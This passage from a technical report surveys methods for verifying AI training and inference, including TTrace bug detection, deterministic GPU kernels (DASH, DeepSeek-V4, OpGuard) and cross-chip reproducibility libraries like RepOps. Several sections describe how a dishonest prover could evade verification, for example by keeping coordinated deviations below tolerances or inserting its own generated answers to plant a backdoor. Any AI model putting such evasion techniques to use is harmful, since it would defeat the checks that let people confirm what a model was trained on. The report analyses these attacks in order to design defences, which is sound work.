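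Another gap in activation fingerprints is that they show only that the model could have processed the text, not that it wrote it. A provider can produce text in any way it likes, run it through the correct model afterwards and submit valid fingerprints.

#### What training would need

All three methods check only the forward pass or its output, and each would need different additions to verify training:

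- Token-DiFR needs a random choice between separate options. Reinforcement learning has one, so the method could check the generated text. It would not show whether the optimizer then used the text correctly. In ordinary training on existing text, there are no sampled tokens to compare.
- Activation-DiFR could compress gradients in the same way as activations. But a prover who knew the random matrix in advance could hide a change in directions that the fingerprint ignores. The verifier should therefore choose the matrix only after the prover has committed to the full gradient.
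- TOPLOC's focus on large values fits gradients poorly. Under AdamW, a weight with small gradients can move as far as one with large gradients. A check of the largest 128 would leave most of the update untested.

A correct gradient does not prove that the prover applied it, so the verifier must also check the optimizer's averages and the new weights. This check should allow a very tight tolerance, because AdamW performs only about a dozen operations per weight and needs no long sums unless training clips the gradient by its overall norm.

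### Separating bugs from rounding in training

*TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) applies tolerances to training itself, including the backward pass. It checks programs that spread training over many GPUs for silent bugs, which make training go wrong without an error message. It runs one training step with the distributed program and one with a simpler program on a single GPU, then compares the activations, gradients and updated weights.

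The thresholds are the differences between two runs of the single-GPU program, the second with its inputs changed by about one rounding error. These differences show how much the model amplifies rounding noise at each point, and therefore how much difference to expect.

The method works only if layers do not enlarge small differences much. Jiang and colleagues show that this is likely for transformers, the usual design for language models, when their weights are newly initialized. The expected relative error in the activations then grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. For gradients, which travel backwards through the network, the bound is proportional to

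C^(L + 1 − l) × ε

where L is the number of layers, l is the layer in question, ε is the relative rounding error of the format and C is a constant close to 1. How close matters a great deal. Over 128 layers, an error grows 3.6-fold if C is 1.01, but about 200,000-fold if C is 1.1.

In BF16 tests with up to 128 layers, errors in bug-free runs stayed near ε, while errors from two bugs reached about 100ε. TTrace detected all 11 known bugs that Jiang and colleagues reproduced in NVIDIA's training software, and found three new ones. TTrace found one of the known bugs in 54 seconds, while that bug took 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to change the loss by 3%.

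TTrace can also overwrite the inputs to each part of the model in both programs with identical values. This removes the differences accumulated in earlier parts and shows which part contains the bug. A verifier could use the same technique to test recorded operations one by one.

These are the most direct results for training, but they concern bugs, and a forger who knows the threshold could try to stay below it by aiming for a deviation of ε instead of 100ε. The tests also cover only a single step near the start of training, and the theory may not hold once the weights have changed a great deal.

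### Can permitted deviations add up?

Checking single operations has the same weakness as checking segments. Because each check starts from the prover's recorded inputs, small coordinated deviations can add up across operations. If 5,000 operations had equal effects on the output, coordinated deviations would add up to about 71 times as much as random ones.

Yao and colleagues reply that the differences between GPUs did not increase with depth in any of their three main models. That is good evidence about honest noise but weak evidence about deviations that a prover has chosen. Their attack is better evidence, because it changed many operations together and still failed against the measured thresholds. But they tried only one method of attack, and each attempt was limited to a single pass through the model.

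In training, deviations can also build up from step to step, and how much this matters depends on the tolerance. Suppose every step of Open-1B moved the weights the same distance, and the prover could shift each step's result by 10⁻⁵ of that distance, always in the same direction. If training neither enlarged nor shrank these shifts, they would add up over 80,957 steps to less than the movement of one step. With a tolerance of 0.4%, the unit roundoff of BF16, they would add up to the movement of about 316 steps, which might be far more than a backdoor needs.

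Su and colleagues' gradient check stopped the attacks they tried, but they claim protection only against deviations that visibly change the gradients of the trained weights. Higher precision would also help, but it would slow training.

Shi warns that correct programs would sometimes fail a test for coordinated attacks that combines many small deviations and checks whether they point in the same direction. The correct version of one gradient operation deviated from the exact result in the same direction in every run. Correct normalization programs showed a consistent bias in the size of their outputs in 56–64% of runs, where unbiased errors would give 50%. A verifier would have to know each program's normal bias before it could treat a consistent direction as a sign of forgery.

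## Deterministic kernels and how much they slow training

If a verifier uses the same software and type of chip as the original run, kernels that add numbers in a fixed order let it compare hashes instead of allowing a tolerance. But a fixed order usually makes the kernels slower, because cores have to wait or do extra work.

### Fixing the order of a shared sum

Suppose 100 groups of threads, called thread blocks, each compute part of one sum. With atomic adds, each block adds its part to a shared total when it finishes, so the order of the additions depends on which blocks finish first. A programmer can fix the order by having each block store its partial sum in its own place in memory, then adding the 100 partial sums in a set order once all the blocks have finished. This takes more memory, and the GPU has to write the partial sums out and read them back.

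The blocks can also take turns. Block 2 adds its part only after block 1 signals that it is done, block 3 waits for block 2, and so on. This needs hardly any extra memory, but a block that finishes early has to wait.

Sometimes the programmer can avoid the shared total by having one block compute the whole sum, but the GPU may then have to read the same data twice.

Attention programs have used all of these methods. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the widely used FlashAttention-2 stores partial sums when it has to be deterministic, and that its successor, FlashAttention-3, makes blocks take turns. A tutorial program for the GPU language Triton computes the gradients in separate passes, so it reads part of the data twice.

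### Why many blocks contribute to one gradient

Attention gives each token three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The program compares the query qᵢ of token i with the key kⱼ of token j to get a score. It turns the scores into weights pᵢⱼ and outputs a weighted sum of the values vⱼ:

oᵢ = Σⱼ pᵢⱼ vⱼ

In the backward pass, let gᵢⱼ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the score for tokens i and j. Apart from a constant factor, the gradients of the queries and keys are

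gradient of qᵢ = Σⱼ gᵢⱼ kⱼ

gradient of kⱼ = Σᵢ gᵢⱼ qᵢ

The values gᵢⱼ form a grid with one row for each query and one column for each key. A query's gradient is a sum along a row, and a key's gradient is a sum down a column. If the program divides the grid among the cores by columns, each query's sum needs contributions from several cores, and if it divides the grid by rows, each key's sum does.

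FlashAttention divides the grid by columns. Each core takes a block of keys and keeps the gradients of those keys and their values in its registers, the fastest memory on the chip. Each query gradient, however, combines contributions from across the blocks, up to 128 of them for a text of 16,384 tokens and blocks of 128 keys. By default, the cores sum these contributions with atomic adds.

### How a fixed order leaves cores idle

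In a language model, a causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so about half the grid of queries and keys is empty. Suppose there are four cores, four query blocks and four key blocks, and each core handles one key block. All four query blocks use key block 1, which holds the earliest tokens, so core 1 has four jobs. Core 4 has only one, because only query block 4 uses key block 4.

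Each job takes a time c to compute and a time r to add to the query gradient. In deterministic mode, FlashAttention-3 works through the query blocks from first to last, and the cores add to each gradient in order of their key blocks. Core 4 finishes computing its only job at time c. It can't add the result until cores 1, 2 and 3 have added theirs, and core 1 reaches query block 4 only after finishing the other three. The four cores therefore need

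4(c + r) + 3r

although there are only ten jobs. Ten jobs shared evenly among four cores would take 2.5(c + r). With n cores, the time is n(c + r) + (n − 1)r, while an even division of the work would take (n + 1)(c + r)/2. For large n, the cores are idle about half the time.

An attention layer repeats this calculation for several independent sets of queries, keys and values, called heads, so a waiting core can sometimes work on another head. Qiang and colleagues say their formulas are meant to guide the design of better schedules, not to predict running times.

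### DASH's schedules

The simpler of the two schedules in *DASH* reverses the order of the query blocks. Every core has a job for the last query block, which now comes first, so core 4 does its only job at the start. It waits for at most three additions, then moves on to a long job from the next head. For an even number of heads m, the total time falls from about mn(c + r) + (n − 1)r to about m(n + 1)(c + r)/2 + (n − 1)r.

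The other schedule starts each core on a different query block. It is easiest to see without a causal mask, as in many image models, where every query uses every key:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core 1 | Query block 1 | Query block 2 | Query block 3 | Query block 4 |
| Core 2 | Query block 2 | Query block 3 | Query block 4 | Query block 1 |
| Core 3 | Query block 3 | Query block 4 | Query block 1 | Query block 2 |
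| Core 4 | Query block 4 | Query block 1 | Query block 2 | Query block 3 |

No query block appears twice in the same column, so two cores never need to add to the same gradient at once. The order of addition is still fixed. For example, the gradient for query block 1 always receives its parts from core 1, then 4, 3 and 2. Qiang and colleagues prove that ordering rules add no time as long as no job has to wait for one at a later step, and this schedule meets that condition.

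With a causal mask, the cores have unequal amounts of work. The schedule therefore pairs the longest column with the shortest, the second longest with the second shortest, and so on. In the small case, key blocks 1 and 4 have five jobs in total, and so do key blocks 2 and 3.

All these schedules are deterministic, but they add in different orders and can give different bits. FlashAttention-3 adds the parts for query block 1 in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, while the schedule in the table uses the order 1, 4, 3, 2. A training record therefore has to name the exact kernel, because a verifier who knows only that training ran in "deterministic mode" can't tell which bits to expect.

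### How much speed DASH recovers

Qiang and colleagues tested the schedules on NVIDIA's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. Each test processed 16,384 tokens in BF16, divided into sequences of 512 to 16,384 tokens. They report that FlashAttention-3's deterministic mode lowers the throughput of the attention backward pass by up to 37.9%, so the same work takes up to 1.6 times as long. Their schedules ran up to 1.28 times as fast as that mode. If both maximum figures applied to the same case, throughput would still be about 20% lower than in the nondeterministic mode.

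The schedule that was best in theory was not always the fastest. For full attention over 16,384 tokens, the staggered schedule was slightly slower than FlashAttention-3. At that length, about 128 cores had to signal one another through the GPU's cache, which takes around 200 clock cycles for a nearby part and over 500 for a distant one. The staggered schedule's version for causal masks also needs about ten extra registers per thread. With large heads, this required more registers than the chip had, so the program moved data to slower memory and the simple reversed schedule was faster.

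Besides attention's backward pass, Qiang and colleagues timed the forward and backward passes of a whole transformer block, the unit that language models repeat. Compared with FlashAttention-3's deterministic mode, their schedules made the block 2–10% faster for three language models and about 4% faster for models with full attention. They say the average gain of about 5% matches their experience of training on thousands of GPUs. Because the baseline is also deterministic, these gains do not measure how much slower the block remains than with atomic adds.

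If attention's backward pass takes 20% of an ordinary training step and determinism makes that pass take 61% longer, the whole step takes about 12% longer. A deterministic kernel 1.28 times as fast as that one would reduce the slowdown to about 5%. Both figures would be higher for long texts, because attention then takes up more of the step.

In the same experiments, Qiang and colleagues repeated one backward pass ten times on identical inputs and recorded the largest difference in any gradient. With atomic adds, it averaged 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ for full attention and 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ with a causal mask. These averages are close to 2⁻¹² and 2⁻¹¹, which suggests that the largest differences were single steps between neighbouring BF16 numbers. With fixed-order kernels, the difference was exactly zero, so the prover gets reproducible gradients in return for slower training.

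Most other operations in training lose little speed when made deterministic, according to Qiang and colleagues. Normalization and the forward pass of attention usually complete each sum within one thread block. Matrix multiplication needs to share a sum between thread blocks only if the kernel uses split-K, which training normally doesn't need because its large batches provide enough work for all the cores.

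### Deterministic kernels in DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek wrote deterministic kernels for its V4 models, which have up to 1.6 trillion weights. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company wanted to repeat training exactly, so that engineers could trace a sudden jump in the loss to its cause. It also wanted training and inference to produce the same bits, which requires batch invariance as well as determinism.

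For attention gradients, DeepSeek uses the separate buffers already described. Two other parts of the backward pass needed different solutions:

- V4 is a mixture-of-experts model, so tokens travel between GPUs to reach their experts. When several GPUs send results to the same buffer, the order of arrival normally decides where each result goes. DeepSeek fixes the order of the tokens on each GPU beforehand and gives each sending GPU its own part of the buffer.
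- One matrix multiplication has only 24 outputs per token. With a small batch, that is too little work to occupy the GPU without split-K. DeepSeek keeps split-K, writes out each partial sum and adds them in a fixed order in a separate kernel.

Batch invariance is harder to achieve efficiently. The simplest way to make attention batch-invariant during text generation is to give each sequence to one core. But given 140 sequences, a GPU with 132 cores would process 132 of them together, then leave 124 cores idle while it processed the other eight. DeepSeek therefore wrote two kernels. The first uses one core per sequence while there are enough sequences to occupy every core. The second spreads each remaining sequence over several cores but adds the numbers in the same order as the first, so both produce the same bits.

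DeepSeek also replaced NVIDIA's cuBLAS library with its own matrix kernels and dropped split-K in most cases. It says the new kernels match or beat ordinary split-K "in most major scenarios", and the whole set of deterministic and batch-invariant kernels has minimal overhead. Both claims are plausible, because DeepSeek wrote these kernels for its own models and hardware, but it gives no percentage for either, so they are hard to compare with measured slowdowns.

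During V4's training, the program also rounds some gradients to BF16 stochastically before the GPUs exchange them. It rounds each number up or down at random, with the nearer BF16 value more likely. A verifier's re-run must reproduce those random choices as well as the order of addition.

### From early measurements to current servers

Deterministic training used to be much slower for some models. In *Randomness in Neural Network Training* (2021), Zhuang and colleagues measured how much deterministic settings slowed neural network training on several GPUs. The overhead varied greatly with the network and the GPU. In the worst cases, it reached 746% on one type of GPU, 241% on another and 196% on a third. An overhead of 746% means training takes about 8.5 times as long.

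Some developers achieved exact repetition despite such slowdowns. Hatta (2026) recounts in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* how Chen and colleagues exactly reproduced six open-source models and one commercial model. They recorded and replayed random choices and patched the operations that varied. Google built the training system for its language model PaLM so that a run restarted from any checkpoint would give bitwise identical results, which is the property a verifier needs when re-running segments of training.

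Most of the recent measurements are of inference, where developers usually want batch invariance as well as run-to-run determinism. Thinking Machines reported that its batch-invariant matrix multiplication had about 20% lower throughput than cuBLAS. SGLang's developers reported an average slowdown of about 34% in the deterministic mode of their program, which is widely used for serving language models.

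*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports larger losses in some cases. For a matrix multiplication from the language model Llama-3.1-8B on an H100, the Thinking Machines kernel reached 194 trillion operations per second, 63% fewer than cuBLAS's 527 trillion. The Thinking Machines kernel did not use split-K or several features of newer GPUs that cuBLAS uses. One batch-invariant program for a type of normalization took up to 50% longer than SGLang's standard kernel, and another version took up to seven times as long as the standard kernel.

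For complete workloads of 4,096 requests, SGLang's deterministic mode had 24–36% lower throughput than its normal mode. The loss was larger when only one request in a batch needed a reproducible answer, because the whole batch goes through the same kernels. In a batch of 11, throughput fell from 931 tokens per second to about 415.

Gond and colleagues propose a system to avoid most of this slowdown. It generates tokens with the normal fast kernels, then checks them in groups of fixed size. Most kernels add in the same order whenever their input has the same shape, so the check always gives the same result. If a token differs from the checked one, the system replaces it, discards everything after it and continues from there. In the test with 11 requests, it reached 911 tokens per second. Even when every request had to be reproducible, it recomputed at most 11% of the tokens.

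This works because small rounding differences usually don't change which token is most probable, so the same token is chosen. In training, however, rounding differences in the gradient pass directly into the weight update. The method could therefore speed up text generation for reinforcement learning, but it would not make the training step itself reproducible.

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) reports the smallest loss of throughput, with deterministic matrix kernels that reach 95–98% of cuBLAS's throughput on H100-generation chips. The paper describes a commercial inference service in which anyone can dispute an answer and have others recompute it. The service builds on llama.cpp, an inference program whose kernels for compressed weights already add numbers in a fixed order. In 10,000 runs on two H100 machines, all the output hashes matched.

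Kernels that stay reproducible when the number of GPUs changes tend to slow computation more. Zhang and colleagues designed such kernels for models whose layers are split across GPUs. With Qwen3-8B on four NVIDIA H20 GPUs, generating answers took 22–63% longer than with ordinary kernels. Batch invariance accounted for 10–33 percentage points of the increase, and independence from the number of GPUs accounted for another 5–30.

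| Source | Workload | Hardware | Baseline | Measured cost | Training or inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and colleagues | Neural networks with deterministic settings | Three types of GPU | Normal settings | Overhead up to 746%, 241% and 196% | Training |
| Qiang and colleagues | Attention backward pass, FlashAttention-3 | H800 | Atomic adds | Up to 37.9% lower throughput | Training |
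| Gond and colleagues | Batch-invariant matrix multiplication | H100 | cuBLAS | 63% lower peak throughput | Inference |
| Gond and colleagues | SGLang, Llama-3.1-8B, 4,096 requests | H100 | SGLang's normal mode | 24–36% lower throughput | Inference |
| Gond and colleagues | SGLang, 11 requests, one needing determinism | H100 | SGLang's normal mode | 56% lower throughput | Inference |
| Alves and colleagues | Deterministic matrix multiplication | H100 generation | cuBLAS | 2–5% lower throughput | Inference |
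| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, 64 requests at a time | Four H20s | Ordinary BF16 kernels | 22–63% higher latency | Inference |

### Why the figures differ

The reported slowdowns vary partly because some are measured as lost throughput and others as added time. A 36% loss of throughput means that the same work takes 56% longer, so the worst result for SGLang's large workloads is close to the 63% increase that Zhang and colleagues measured. The figures also depend on whether they cover one kernel or a whole program. A slow kernel that takes up a tenth of the running time has little effect on the total.

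The slowdown depends more on the kind of determinism required. A verifier who repeats training on the prover's setup needs only run-to-run determinism, not batch invariance. Batch invariance requires the kernel to add in the same order for every batch size, which rules out many efficient ways of dividing the work. The inference figures above therefore tend to overstate how much determinism would slow a repeat of ordinary training.

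A large training batch also usually has enough parallel work to keep the cores busy without split-K, which servers often need when generating text. But in attention's backward pass, multiple cores add to the same sums whatever the batch size, so discussions of how much determinism slows training focus mostly on that operation.

The results also depend on how much work programmers have put into the kernels. NVIDIA has tuned cuBLAS for years, while Zhang and colleagues say theirs is a demonstration and not fully optimized. DASH's gains came from changing the schedule while keeping the gradients deterministic. Some of the measured slowdown therefore comes from immature software and should shrink, although DASH's tests on long sequences show that communication between cores also limits speed.

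### Why reinforcement learning needs reproducible text

In reinforcement learning, the model trains on text that it has generated. A basic form of the update is

θ ← θ + μ × average of [R(a) × ∇ log π(a, θ)]

where θ stands for the weights, μ is the step size, a is a token that the model generated, R(a) is its reward and π(a, θ) is the probability that the model gave it. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the weights.

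The formula holds only if the tokens were sampled from the same probabilities π that appear in the gradient. When generation and training use separate programs that round differently, the model is in effect trained on text from a slightly different model.

Zhang and colleagues removed this mismatch by making both programs add in the same tree. Suppose a matrix entry has eight partial sums. Their kernels always compute

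((1 + 2) + (3 + 4)) + ((5 + 6) + (7 + 8))

One GPU can evaluate the whole expression, two can each compute half and then add the results, or four can each start with one pair. The additions are grouped the same way in every case, so the result is identical bit for bit. With these kernels and batch-invariant ones for the other operations, outputs were identical across all twelve combinations of batch size and GPU count that had previously given different answers.

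They then trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on school mathematics problems. The probabilities in the two programs matched exactly throughout. The model eventually solved 73% of the problems on its first attempt, versus 68% with only batch-invariant kernels and 60% with ordinary ones. The result comes from one small model on one task, but it suggests some developers would want reproducible generation even if nobody checked their work.

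Reproducible generation also lets a verifier check that the model wrote the text it was trained on. If the prover records the generated text, the verifier can repeat the update without generating anything, but this shows only that the prover trained on the recorded text. A dishonest prover could insert its own answers, for example to plant a backdoor, and then train on them correctly. With reproducible generation, the verifier can load the checkpoint, use the recorded prompts and random seeds, and check whether the model produces exactly the same text.

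### Comparing production runs bit for bit

ByteDance uses a system called OpGuard to find software errors by comparing large training runs bit for bit (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). It has used the system on jobs with up to 512 accelerators. When a run behaves strangely, engineers repeat part of it alongside a reference run, such as one using an earlier software version. OpGuard fingerprints the inputs and outputs of operations such as attention and normalization in both runs. It then matches the corresponding operations and reports the first one whose fingerprints differ.

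An exact comparison is useful only if correct runs agree, so OpGuard first controls the ordinary sources of variation:

- It fixes all random seeds and the order of the data.
- It turns on deterministic algorithms, fixes the choice of library kernels and disables automatic selection by speed.
- It fixes the route and order in which GPUs add their results together.
- When a run starts from a checkpoint, it restores the random-number generators, the position in the data and the step counters as well as the weights and the optimizer's state.
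- When two runs split their layers over different numbers of GPUs, it can make each GPU perform the complete calculation, so that the split no longer affects the order of addition.

OpGuard does not control thread timing, and Zhou and colleagues count it as a bug if timing changes a custom kernel's output. This standard is also useful for a training record, because a verifier cannot reproduce the timing.

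One case shows how small an error can be at first. In a run on about a thousand GPUs that trained a model on text and images, an alert went off after more than 3,000 steps. A kernel that computes gradients for the token embeddings, the numbers that represent each token at the model's input, had let threads interfere with one another, corrupting a few rows. When the loss first differed from that of a correct run, the gap was only about 0.00001. Engineers searched for the cause for five days without success, but with OpGuard, finding it took about 15 minutes. The faulty kernel had been part of PyTorch for seven years.

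Zhou and colleagues examined 20 such production failures. Several would also have made an honest prover fail an exact check. In one, the deterministic setting was off for attention's backward pass. In another, different kinds of machines added gradients in different orders because their network connections differed. In a third, two versions of the AdamW optimizer accumulated numbers differently.

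### The case against tolerances

Zhou and colleagues argue that comparisons with a tolerance are "inherently ambiguous". A difference of 10⁻⁴ may be harmless in next-token scores but indicate a serious bug if it appears in the loss. A high tolerance can also hide small systematic errors, such as a gradient with a few rows missing.

A version of OpGuard without controls on nondeterminism, which accepted differences of up to 10⁻⁵, identified the same first faulty operation as the full system in only 10 of the 20 failures. With a tolerance of 10⁻³, it did so in 7. TTrace, the debugging method of Jiang and colleagues, flagged 11 of the 20 failures and missed those with very small corruptions. On average it narrowed the fault down to about 46 kernels.

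This is strong evidence for exact comparison when engineers control both runs, but weaker evidence against all tolerances, because the limits of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³ were the same for every operation. Shi and Yao and colleagues calculate a separate limit for each one. A verifier with a different type of chip may also be unable to get an exact match and may need a tolerance despite its ambiguity.

Exact comparison also raises false alarms. When engineers first applied OpGuard to a new model or type of chip, they typically found 2 to 10 harmless differences, mostly in unused memory. After they wrote a rule to ignore each one, OpGuard raised no false alarms in the 20 cases. A verifier who compares only checkpoints would avoid many of these differences, since a checkpoint should contain only numbers that affect the rest of training.

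How much OpGuard slows training depends on how much it records. Training took 1.25 to 1.45 times as long in its default debugging mode, and 1.8 to 1.95 times as long when it recorded every operation. A mode that checks only some of the communication between devices added at most 1%. These figures measure the slowdown from fingerprinting and don't include any from deterministic kernels.

OpGuard keeps its overhead low by using a simple fingerprint. It XORs all the values in an array together, which records whether the number of ones in each bit position is odd or even. A single changed bit always changes the fingerprint, but swapping two rows does not, and two identical errors can cancel out. Random faults rarely leave the fingerprint unchanged, but a forger could deliberately make changes that do, so a verifier would need a cryptographic hash instead.

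### When an honest prover's hardware is wrong

Deterministic kernels guarantee matching results only if the chips work correctly. Chips sometimes produce a wrong number without an error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. OpGuard found 21 machines at ByteDance that did this during training. All had passed the manufacturers' health checks, and further stress tests confirmed the faults.

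In one case, a single wrong bit sent a token to the wrong group of experts. The program later crashed in the backward pass because the sizes of two arrays no longer matched. The error first appeared at step 4,232, and engineers needed 14 days to find it without OpGuard. The crash revealed this error, but a wrong bit in a gradient could enter the weights without causing a crash and remain in every later checkpoint.

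If a verifier then re-ran that segment on working chips, the result would not match the record, even though the prover had used the right data, code and settings. More re-runs would not help, because every correct run would agree with the verifier. ByteDance met a similar problem when a failure in a run on 1,024 machines disappeared in a repeat on 512, because the smaller run did not include the faulty machine.

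Alves and colleagues also found that faulty memory made some of their results differ during testing. They solved this by requiring error-correcting memory, which detects and repairs flipped bits in stored data but does not correct wrong results from a core's arithmetic unit. Their service fines operators whose answers fail the check, and they argue that determinism protects honest operators from these fines. The faults at ByteDance show that this protection also depends on the hardware.

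Provers can reduce the risk by checking for faults during training. ByteDance's lightest check adds at most 1% overhead, and a developer who finds a faulty machine can return to the last good checkpoint before publishing the record. The verifier could investigate a single mismatch instead of treating it as proof of forgery. Fingerprints of individual operations would show whether the first error came from one operation on one machine with correct inputs, and stress tests could show whether that machine still makes mistakes. But intermittent faults may not reappear in those tests, and a prover who has forged a small change could falsely blame the hardware.

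## Getting identical results on different chips

Deterministic kernels produce bit-identical results on one type of chip, but a verifier often has another type, which adds numbers in a different order and approximates functions differently. Developers can get identical results across chips by writing every operation so that each chip does the same arithmetic in the same order. Alternatively, the prover can record how it rounded so that the verifier can round the same way. With either method, the parties can compare hashes and trace a disagreement to a single operation.

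### One order of addition for every chip

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for checking work done by untrusted computers. The system comes from Gensyn, the company behind Open-1B, and relies on RepOps (Reproducible Operators), a library that replaces PyTorch's operations with versions that give the same bits on different chips.

Matrix multiplication shows how this works. Each entry of the product of matrices A and B is a sum of K terms:

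Cᵢⱼ = Aᵢ₁B₁ⱼ + Aᵢ₂B₂ⱼ + … + AᵢₖBₖⱼ (with k = K in the last term)

A matrix multiplication program has three nested loops, over the rows i, the columns j and the terms of each entry's sum. The entries do not affect one another, so a chip can compute them in parallel and in any order. Only the order in which an entry's terms are added can change its bits, so RepOps runs the first two loops in parallel and the third in sequence, from the first term to the last.

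For large matrices, this still leaves plenty of parallel work. The product of two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices has over a million entries, while a GPU has several thousand basic arithmetic units. According to Gensyn's *Internals*, the documentation for the current version, the kernels adjust how many entries they handle at once to suit each chip's memory, but never change how they split the sum.

The fixed order rules out some of the fastest ways to use a GPU. RepOps can't use split-K kernels that choose how to divide a sum according to the chip. It also can't control the order in which a tensor core adds a group of products within one instruction. The size of that group differs between generations of chip, and the programmer can't change it. The version that Arun and colleagues tested supported only FP32, because chips follow the floating-point standard more consistently in FP32 than in FP16.

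### Functions, fused operations and random numbers

Chips also give different results for functions such as exp, because they approximate them with different lookup tables and formulas. RepOps replaces these functions with its own versions, which Gensyn describes as correctly rounded, meaning that they return the representable number closest to the true value. For example, e¹ is about 2.71828182846, and the two nearest FP32 numbers are about 2.71828175 and 2.71828198. The first is closer, so every correctly rounded version of exp must return it. A program can compute this result by using extra digits and rounding once at the end.

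Donaghy and colleagues list several other differences that they had to remove before training Open-1B with RepOps:

- **Fused multiply-add.** Many chips can compute a × b + c in one instruction that rounds only at the end, or in two instructions that each round. With three significant digits, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 gives 0.0001 if the chip rounds once. If it rounds the product to 1.02 first, the result is 0. Compilers choose between the two methods differently on different hardware, so RepOps forced separate rounding everywhere.
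- **Numbers very close to zero.** Apple's GPUs replace the tiniest numbers, called subnormals, with zero. NVIDIA GPUs and ordinary processors keep them by default. RepOps makes every chip replace them with zero, because that is the only behaviour all of them can share.
- **Division.** To divide by a whole number, a CPU rounds the exact quotient, while NVIDIA's software multiplies by a rounded reciprocal. The results can differ in the last bit, so Open-1B's code uses the reciprocal on all hardware when it averages gradients.
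- **Random numbers.** The same seed can give different numbers on different chips. RepOps computes each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the division of work among threads has no effect.

Random numbers can also differ between GPUs from the same manufacturer. Srivastava and colleagues found that PyTorch produced the same random numbers on five types of NVIDIA GPU only when a program requested up to 40,960 at a time. When it requested 40,961, one of the five produced different numbers. They solved this by requesting the numbers in smaller blocks.

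Any of these conventions works if both parties use it. But Gensyn's current documentation describes sums that use fused multiply-add, while the Open-1B kernels kept the two roundings separate. A training record therefore has to name both the library and its version. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* that a driver update can also change the bits, even if the program stays the same, because the driver sometimes translates a kernel into machine code when the kernel loads.

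Microsoft's earlier library, *RepDL* (Xie, Zhang and Chen, 2025), takes much the same approach, combining correctly rounded functions with a fixed order for every sum. The default order is sequential, and a separately named version adds in pairs, which suits cases with few sums to compute in parallel. It also gives separate names to formulas that are equal in exact arithmetic but round differently, such as two ways of computing a normalization. Unlike the Open-1B version of RepOps, RepDL uses fused multiply-add, so the two libraries' results would not generally match.

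RepDL supports only FP32. Xie and colleagues expect it to slow programs "mildly" but give no measurements. Microsoft's *RepDL* repository describes the project as "for academic and non-production purposes". There is much more evidence about the overhead of RepOps.

### How much RepOps slows the computation

Arun and colleagues compared RepOps with PyTorch running NVIDIA's optimized kernels, both in FP32. An overhead of 100% means the work takes twice as long.

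| Workload | GPU | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication, size 256 | GPUs tested | About 200% |
| Matrix multiplication, large | T4 | About 35% |
| Matrix multiplication, large | RTX 3090 | 60–70% |
| DistilBERT (66 million weights), inference | T4 / A100 | 74% / 84% |
| DistilBERT, training | T4 / A100 | 258% / 312% |
| Llama-1B, inference | T4 / A100 | 218% / 58% |
| Llama-1B, training | T4 / A100 | 374% / 67% |
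| Llama-8B, inference | A100, 80 GB | 98% |
| Llama-8B, fine-tuning a small set of added weights | A100, 80 GB | 126% |

The matrix figures for the T4 and RTX 3090 come from the paper's measurements section. Elsewhere, the paper gives overheads for large matrices of under 30% and of 30–60%, so these figures are best read as approximate.

Overhead is highest for small matrices because they offer less parallel work. This helps explain why DistilBERT has a larger training overhead than Llama-1B on the A100, but DistilBERT also uses several operations that Llama does not and that Arun and colleagues had not optimized. They attribute Llama-1B's high overhead on the T4 to that GPU's smaller and slower memory.

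The figure of 67% for training Llama-1B is encouraging, but its baseline is FP32 training. Most developers train large models in BF16 or lower precision, using tensor cores that are much faster. Against that baseline, reproducibility costs far more. Donaghy and colleagues compared RepOps with optimized PyTorch in BF16, using Open-1B's architecture and data on H100s:

| | Eight GPUs | 48 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
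| PyTorch, BF16 | 288,000 tokens per second | 1,136,000 |
| RepOps, BF16 | 23,600 (12.2 times slower) | 129,100 (8.8 times slower) |
| RepOps, 8-bit integers | 42,100 (6.8 times slower) | 217,500 (5.2 times slower) |

The gap narrows on 48 GPUs because communication takes up a larger share of PyTorch's time than of RepOps's. This cluster had a slow network, so the gap might narrow less on a faster one.

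Open-1B used the 8-bit version for the matrix multiplications in its main layers. Tensor cores can multiply 8-bit integers and add the products as 32-bit integers. Integer addition involves no rounding, so the order of the additions doesn't affect the result as long as the total fits in 32 bits. Open-1B also used integer addition in attention's backward pass, where it accumulated the gradient of the queries in 64-bit fixed-point numbers (integers with a fixed scale) so that the order of parallel additions wouldn't change the result.

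But converting the weights and other numbers to 8 bits loses information. After 400 billion tokens, Open-1B's training loss was about 0.2 higher than that of a BF16 model trained in PyTorch on the same data. For comparison, Open-1B's loss on held-out text fell by 0.2 over its last 350 billion tokens. The slowdown of 5.2 to 6.8 times doesn't account for this higher training loss.

The original RepOps covered only single-GPU setups. For Open-1B, Donaghy and colleagues also fixed the order in which GPUs combine their gradients. In an isolated test, this took 1.13 times as long as with NVIDIA's communication library across two machines, and 3.54 times as long across six. Numbers of machines that are not powers of two, such as six, need extra exchanges.

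RepOps imposes this overhead on the prover throughout training, even if nobody checks the result. Badash and colleagues avoid this by letting the prover use ordinary kernels and having the verifier imitate the prover's chip in software.

### Sums that come out the same in any order

Adding numbers in a fixed order doesn't ensure identical results if chips round differently inside an operation that the programmer can't divide. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for MXFP4, a 4-bit format that recent AMD and NVIDIA chips can multiply directly. The format's specification fixes how chips store the numbers but leaves the order and rounding of sums to the manufacturer. CertiSum checks whether a sum could have been rounded. If it couldn't, every order gives the same result.

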